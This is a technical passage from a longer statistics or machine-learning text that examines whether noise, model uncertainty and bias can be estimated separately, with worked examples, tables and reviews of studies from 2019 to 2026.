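| Learned error prediction | Bias and model uncertainty together | Errors on held-out examples and a separate noise estimate | The new inputs lie where there are no recorded errors, or the noise estimate already contains the bias |
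| Discrepancy term | Bias in a model with meaningful parameters | Real outcomes and a prior for the discrepancy | The discrepancy and the parameters explain the same data, or the forecast extrapolates |
| Comparison of model families | A wrong hypothesis space | Several different models, and held-out outcomes to choose between them | All the families share the error |
| Predictive check | A wrong hypothesis space | Held-out outcomes | The chosen summary misses the fault, or the population changes later |
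| Ensemble disagreement about real data | A wrong simulator | Simulated training data, real observations and a baseline level of disagreement | The wrong simulator can still imitate the observations, or the networks agree on a wrong answer |
| Conformal prediction | Wrong overall coverage, whatever its cause | Held-out outcomes from the same population as the new data | The population changes, or the user needs correct coverage at each input |

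## Whether the three sources can be measured separately

The variance split estimates only inherent noise and model uncertainty, but mis-specification can also cause forecast errors. The effect of a wrong model must therefore end up in one of the two estimates or be missing from both. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that mis-specification inflates the noise estimate and makes the estimate of model (epistemic) uncertainty too low. Waegeman and Hüllermeier had earlier defended measuring epistemic uncertainty as if the model were correct.

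### Noise, bias and variance

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of outcomes at some input, and $\hat p$ the forecast that training produces there. The forecast depends on which dataset was collected and on the random start. Write $D(p,q)$ for the extra expected loss from forecasting $q$ when the truth is $p$. The expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{D(p^*,\bar p)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{variance}},$$

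where $\bar p$ is the central forecast, the one with the smallest average $D(\bar p,\hat p)$. With squared error, $\bar p$ is the plain average and the terms are those derived earlier for held-out errors. With logarithmic loss, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\bar p$ is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and training gives a forecast of 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. The central forecast is 0.75. The expected loss of 0.619 nats consists of 0.500 from noise, 0.007 from bias and 0.112 from variance.

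If training gives a prediction of 0.5 every time, the variance is zero and the bias is 0.193 nats. The networks in an ensemble then all agree, so the entropy split gives a model uncertainty of zero and a noise of 0.693 nats, which is the true noise plus the entire bias.

Bias has two causes. Mis-specification is the distance between the best-in-class model and the truth. Estimation bias is a systematic difference between the typical fit and the best-in-class model, caused by limited data and by regularisation, such as penalties on large weights. Jiménez and colleagues consider estimation bias the more important cause in deep learning, because large networks can approximate almost any function. Bias can therefore distort the split even when the model is correctly specified.

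A Bayesian prior also causes estimation bias. In the unknown-mean example, the posterior after four observations is centred at $16/17$ of their average. If the true mean is 3, the centre is too low by 0.18 on average.

### A task with a known answer

To see where the bias goes, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a known process:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4, \qquad x \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1.2,\,0.5).$$

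Below $x = 0.4$, the data have almost no noise, but the sine wave goes through more than seven full cycles. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 examples has roughly 18 points covering those cycles.

A deep ensemble whose members output a mean and a variance did not fit much of the wave. Its estimate of the noise variance was large on the left, where the true noise is close to zero, and its model uncertainty there stayed low. With 500 examples, the noise estimate improved on the right but remained too high on the left.

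Training methods such as the $\beta$-weighted loss reduce the variance output's influence on how the mean forecast is fitted. This can make the forecast more accurate, but the noise estimate still includes any error that remains.

### What a ten-member ensemble leaves out

The variance term has two parts of its own. If $\hat f$ is the mean forecast, $D$ the dataset and $s$ the random start, the law of total variance gives

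$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_s(\hat f \mid D)\big]}_{\text{random starts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat f \mid D]\big)}_{\text{different datasets}}.$$

All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement can only estimate the part of model uncertainty that comes from random initialization. To also measure the part that comes from the training data, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the known process and trained ten networks on each. They call the resulting 200 forecasts the reference distribution. The table compares its average variance with the model uncertainty that several methods estimated from a single dataset.

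| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data (bootstrap) | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

The deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and less than a third with 500. Training each member on a resample of the dataset did not help, perhaps because resampling adds no new points.

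They repeated the comparison on 1.2 million taxi trips in New York, cutting the data into 100 separate parts and training five networks on each part to predict the logarithm of the trip's duration. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random starts and 0.0033 from different datasets. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance of 0.0083, fairly close to the 0.0096 from random starts.

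The taxi data support the claim about bias less strongly. The ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, close to the reference value of 0.1218, although the gap was larger where the forecasts were most biased. The reference value was the variance output of networks trained on all 1.2 million trips, so both figures include any bias that remains with that much data.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds, to check for bias separately on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and to combine several methods. The lower-bound advice suits ensembles but does not hold in general, because in their own table the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave variances far above the reference. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the process. Poor sampling is a likely cause for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo,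 because with 100 examples its estimate of the noise standard deviation was off by 7.9 on average, while the true value never exceeds 1.

If the model is correct, an exact posterior captures the variation across datasets that the ensemble misses. In the unknown-mean example with four observations, least-squares estimates have a variance of 0.0625 across datasets, and the exact posterior computed from one dataset has a variance of 0.059. The two variances no longer agree when the model is mis-specified. With one normal fitted to two clusters, the posterior variance was about a fifth of the variance across datasets.

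The reference distribution is also a limited standard because it measures only how much forecasts vary. A procedure that always produced the same wrong forecast would get a value of zero.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If the two parts of the split measured different things, an image could be high on one and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this by ranking ImageNet images by expected entropy and by mutual information. It used twelve methods that give a distribution over class probabilities, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. The two rankings were similar, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

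Some correlation between model uncertainty and noise is expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and networks therefore know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this expected correlation at 0.45 at most, which is the highest rank correlation between a model-uncertainty estimate and the disagreement of human annotators. This limit may be too low, because annotator disagreement is a rough measure with many ties, and most of the noise estimates themselves had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46 with it.

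The mathematics of classification can explain much of the rest. A network computes a score and turns it into a probability, and the same doubt about the score matters more when the probability is near one half. Suppose two equally likely weight settings give scores one unit above and below some average:

| Average score | Two forecasts | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (clear image) | 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.116 | 0.009 |
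| 0 (ambiguous image) | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.582 | 0.111 |

In both rows, the weight settings give scores two units apart, but both measures are much higher for the ambiguous image. The two measures would therefore be strongly correlated in an ensemble whose scores varied equally for every image, even if it estimated each image's ambiguity perfectly.

Mucsányi and colleagues obtained much better separation by pairing two unrelated estimators, the Mahalanobis distance in feature space and the uncertainty of a single ordinary network. The correlation between the two fell to 0.15, and the distance was unrelated to annotator disagreement. But the distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, so the pair separates noise from distribution shift and does not measure uncertainty about the weights. The researchers had also trained the distance method on images with the same level of corruption as the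 test images, and its advantage over other methods disappeared at the next level up.

### When weights and noise can explain the same data

Networks with latent noise variables have a more serious form of the problem. Depeweg and colleagues developed their version of the split for such networks, which take an unobserved random number $z$ as an extra input for every example:

$$y = f(x, z; w) + \varepsilon.$$

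The network transforms $z$, so the resulting noise can take almost any shape, including the two branches of a road fork. The distribution over $w$ represents model uncertainty, while $z$ and $\varepsilon$ represent noise.

Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that the weights and the latent variables can take over each other's work. Their simplest case has one unit, which computes $w(x+z)$ before a fixed non-linear step. For any positive number $C$, replace $w$ by $w/C$ and each $z$ by $(C-1)x + Cz$. The product becomes

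$$\frac{w}{C}\big(x + (C-1)x + Cz\big) = w(x+z),$$

so the fit to the training data is exactly as good. If the true weight is 2 and $C = 0.5$, the new weight is 4. At a new input the network draws a fresh $z$ that does not depend on $x$, so the forecast has twice the correct slope and twice the correct noise from $z$.

More data can raise the posterior density of this wrong combination relative to the true one. Suppose the average of $x^2$ is 2 and $z$ has a variance of 1. With $C = 0.5$, the average square of the replaced values is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75$, below the true value of 1. The prior on $z$ favours small values, so each example adds about 0.125 nats in favour of the wrong combination. The prior on the weight counts only once, so enough examples outweigh it. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the true combination almost certainly has a lower joint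 posterior density than some wrong alternative.

The proof concerns the highest point of the joint posterior over weights and latent variables. If we average over $z$ in the one-weight example, the distribution of $y$ at each $x$ depends on $w$, so we can learn the right value of $w$ from the data. For real networks this average is intractable, so the quality of the split depends on how we approximate it.

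Yacoby and colleagues tested mean-field variational inference on data that follow one of two curves at random. They started the optimisation from several points, including the true weights. In four of five datasets, the solution with the best objective value fitted the training data poorly and put probability where there were no data. Their remedy forces the inferred $z$ values to be independent of the inputs and to follow the prior on $z$. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) had already used a divergence other than the usual one because it seemed to split the uncertainty better, but noted that this claim needed more study.

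### Studies from 2026 that report separation

Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, used a new population to test whether model uncertainty can be measured separately from noise. They trained an ensemble of five networks on resampled data from ADNI, a North American study with 2,039 usable participants, then applied it without further training to 300 patients from OASIS-3, a cohort in St. Louis. They reasoned that if the separation works, model uncertainty should rise and noise should stay about the same.

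| Quantity forecast | Model uncertainty, OASIS-3 relative to ADNI | Noise, OASIS-3 relative to ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia rating | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Orientation score | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 1.47 | 1.09 |

The ensemble's model uncertainty also helped identify errors. Balanced accuracy at predicting the next diagnosis fell from 88% to 75% on the new cohort, and the 30% of records with the highest model uncertainty contained about 61% of the wrong diagnoses.

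The pattern could also be explained by OASIS-3 having more patients with established dementia, because both estimates were already higher for such patients within ADNI. For the dementia rating, the average standard deviation from model uncertainty was 0.12 for healthy participants, 0.60 for those with mild impairment and 0.96 for those with dementia. The corresponding noise figures were 0.58, 0.90 and 1.29. If each group had made up a third of ADNI's test cases, average model uncertainty would have been 1.20 times as high and average noise 1.11 times as high, without any patient being less familiar to the model.

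OASIS-3 also lacks six of the cognitive inputs, which Hariharan and colleagues filled in with averages from the training data. They expect that this limited the rise in model uncertainty.

The formula used by Hariharan and colleagues can also count noise as model uncertainty. The network forecasts ten visits in sequence and feeds each sampled value into the next step. The formula subtracts the current step's noise from the total variance and attributes the remainder to the model. In a random walk with known weights, where every step adds noise with a variance of 1, the total variance after two steps is 2. Subtracting the current step's noise leaves 1, which the formula attributes to the model although it is all noise from the first step.

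Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, checked each part of the entropy split against an outside signal. Their ensemble of five image networks classified facial expressions in photographs, each labelled by ten people. They used disagreement among the labellers to check the noise estimate and corrupted photographs to check the model uncertainty estimate.

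| Outside signal | Noise estimate | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among voters (rank correlation) | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| Corrupted or clean photograph (AUROC) | 0.587 | 0.599 |

Each estimate did better on its own signal, but the differences were small, especially for corruption. Inoshita and Ueno acknowledge that both estimates rise when photographs are corrupted and describe the separation as conditional.

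The system is meant to reject corrupted photographs and keep ambiguous but genuine faces. With a threshold on model uncertainty that rejected 70% of corrupted photographs, it kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% for a threshold on a single network's confidence. But rejecting 70% of all photographs at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. Ambiguous faces evidently tended to have higher model uncertainty than corrupted photographs, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

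In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) train a separate output to predict how much annotators disagree and use it as the noise estimate. They estimate model uncertainty from the variance between five other outputs. On restaurant reviews, one version's noise estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble. On a dataset of emotions, the correlation was only 0.18. Mukherjee and colleagues say the two estimates cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters, but all the outputs use the same features and could still learn similar functions of them.

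### Whether such checks could detect bias counted as noise

The Alzheimer's comparison could not detect bias that is counted as noise. If half of the noise estimate were really bias in both ADNI and OASIS-3, the ratio of the two cohorts' estimates would still be close to 1. A stable noise estimate is therefore equally consistent with pure noise and with a bias that the network carries from one population to the other.

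Rank correlations have a similar weakness. If a network doubled every noise estimate, the ranking of the photographs would stay the same and the correlation would still be 0.657. A bias that is largest for the most ambiguous faces could even raise the correlation.

The correlation uses only part of the information in the votes. Ten votes on one photograph are repeated outcomes at the same input, so they give an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on a model. One could compare the entropy of the votes with the network's expected entropy, both in nats. If the network counted bias as noise, its expected entropy would be too high. This comparison requires networks trained on individual votes, but Inoshita and Ueno trained theirs on the majority label. If 60% of people see anger in a face, the majority of ten voters will choose anger about 73% of the time, with ties broken at random. A perfect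 network trained on such labels would give anger a probability of 0.73 and so understate the disagreement.

Mukherjee and colleagues train a separate output on annotator disagreement. This avoids one source of bias in the noise estimate, because the target no longer depends on the network's own errors. The method needs several annotators per example, so it cannot be used for forecasts of electricity demand or taxi trips, which have no annotators.

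A direct test is to hold the noise fixed and change the bias. With the parabola used earlier and unlimited data from the same process, the estimated noise variance is 0.099 for a straight line and 0.01 for a quadratic model. The noise is the same in both cases, so the estimate cannot be measuring noise alone. Fitting a more flexible model allows the same comparison on real data, although two models might agree only because they share a bias.

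### Axioms for a measure of model uncertainty

Even if the posterior were perfect, mutual information might not be the right summary of it. Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a good measure should have. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) summarises the case against mutual information as three failures: it is not largest under complete ignorance, it does not always rise when the plausible forecasts spread out around the same average, and it changes when all the forecasts shift by the same amount.

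They prefer a split proposed in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which applies the law of total variance to one class at a time. If $p$ is the forecast probability of the class under one setting of the weights and $\bar p$ the average over settings, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The expected value is the noise, and the variance is the model uncertainty. Some simple cases with two classes allow a comparison:

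| Equally likely forecasts | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.160 |
| every value from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The objection about shifts is correct. Moving the forecasts from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 1 leaves their variance at 0.010 but almost quadruples mutual information. Whether this counts against mutual information depends on what it is used for. Under logarithmic loss, the difference between 0.8 and 1 matters more than the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, because a forecast of 1 has an infinite loss if the event does not happen.

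The objection about spread seems to be mistaken. Spreading the forecasts around the same average does not change the total entropy, but it lowers the expected entropy because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy, so it always rises.

No measure of model uncertainty can both increase with the spread of the forecasts and be largest under complete ignorance, if a uniform distribution represents ignorance. An even split between forecasts of 0 and 1 has the same average as the uniform distribution but is more spread out, so a measure that increases with spread must give it a higher value. The variance, for example, is 0.250 for the even split and 0.083 for the uniform distribution. A user has to give up one of the two requirements or represent ignorance in another way.

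Wimmer and colleagues also question whether model uncertainty and noise should add up to the total uncertainty. In classification, the total depends only on the average forecast. When forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 spread out to 0.1 and 0.9, the total entropy stays at 0.693 nats, so the noise estimate has to fall from 0.673 to 0.325 as model uncertainty rises, even though the process is no less random. The label-wise variance has the same defect, because its total stays at 0.25. With a numerical outcome, this need not happen, because a network can change its mean forecast and its noise variance independently.

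### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* replaces the search for the right axioms with a question about use. The user names the possible actions $a$ and the loss $\ell(a,y)$ that each would cause if the outcome were $y$. The uncertainty of a forecast $p$ is the expected loss of the best action according to that forecast:

$$h[p] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\ell(a,y)\big].$$

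Suppose a power company can inspect a line or leave it alone. An unnecessary inspection costs 1 and a missed fault costs 10. If the probability of a fault is $p$, the expected cost is $1-p$ for inspecting and $10p$ for leaving the line alone, and the uncertainty is the smaller of the two. It is largest at $p = 1/11$, where the expected costs are equal, whereas entropy is largest at $p = 1/2$.

The choice of measure also changes which disagreements matter. In the table, the reducible loss is how much the loss would fall on average if we learned which of two equally likely weight settings is right.

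| Two forecasts of a fault | Mutual information | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.16 | 0.034 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.102 | 0 |

Inspection is the better choice whether the forecast is 0.5 or 0.9, so learning which forecast is right saves nothing. Mutual information ranks the two lines in the opposite order.

Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as the expected fall in $h$ after unlimited new data. This part depends on the loss, how the model learns and how the data is collected. Young's hidden coin illustrates the dependence on data collection. The definition does not require a Bayesian model.

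On this view, mutual information estimates how much unlimited data would reduce the entropy, and expected entropy estimates how much would remain. Both estimates can be poor. For the coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, they were 0.193 and 0.500 nats, out of a total of 0.693. Unlimited tosses would leave the entropy at 0.693 if the coin is in fact fair, and reduce it to zero if the coin always lands heads. The estimates match neither case because they average over all the coins that the user has not yet ruled out. Bickford Smith and colleagues also attribute the entanglement that Mucsányi and colleagues found to error in estimates from limited data. Such error may explain part of the entanglement, but in the example with two scores the correlation came from converting scores into probabilities.

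Mutual information can still be useful for choosing which example to label next. In experiments on active learning, where a model selects its own training examples, choosing by mutual information led to better models than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information tracks how much a single new label would reveal about the weights, which matters more when the model will receive only a few labels.

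The framework treats the model's own uncertainty, the spread of real outcomes and the loss that the forecast really incurs as separate quantities. They come apart under mis-specification, as with the single normal distribution fitted to two clusters. After unlimited data:

| Loss | Model's stated uncertainty | Actual expected loss | Lowest possible loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
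| Logarithmic | 1.42 | 3.42 | 2.05 | 1.37 |

The stated uncertainty is irreducible by the paper's definition, because more data would not change it, but it is far below the actual loss in both rows. As with the road fork, the excess depends on which loss is used. Measuring the excess requires real outcomes and the lowest possible loss, which is usually known only for simulations or data with repeated outcomes.
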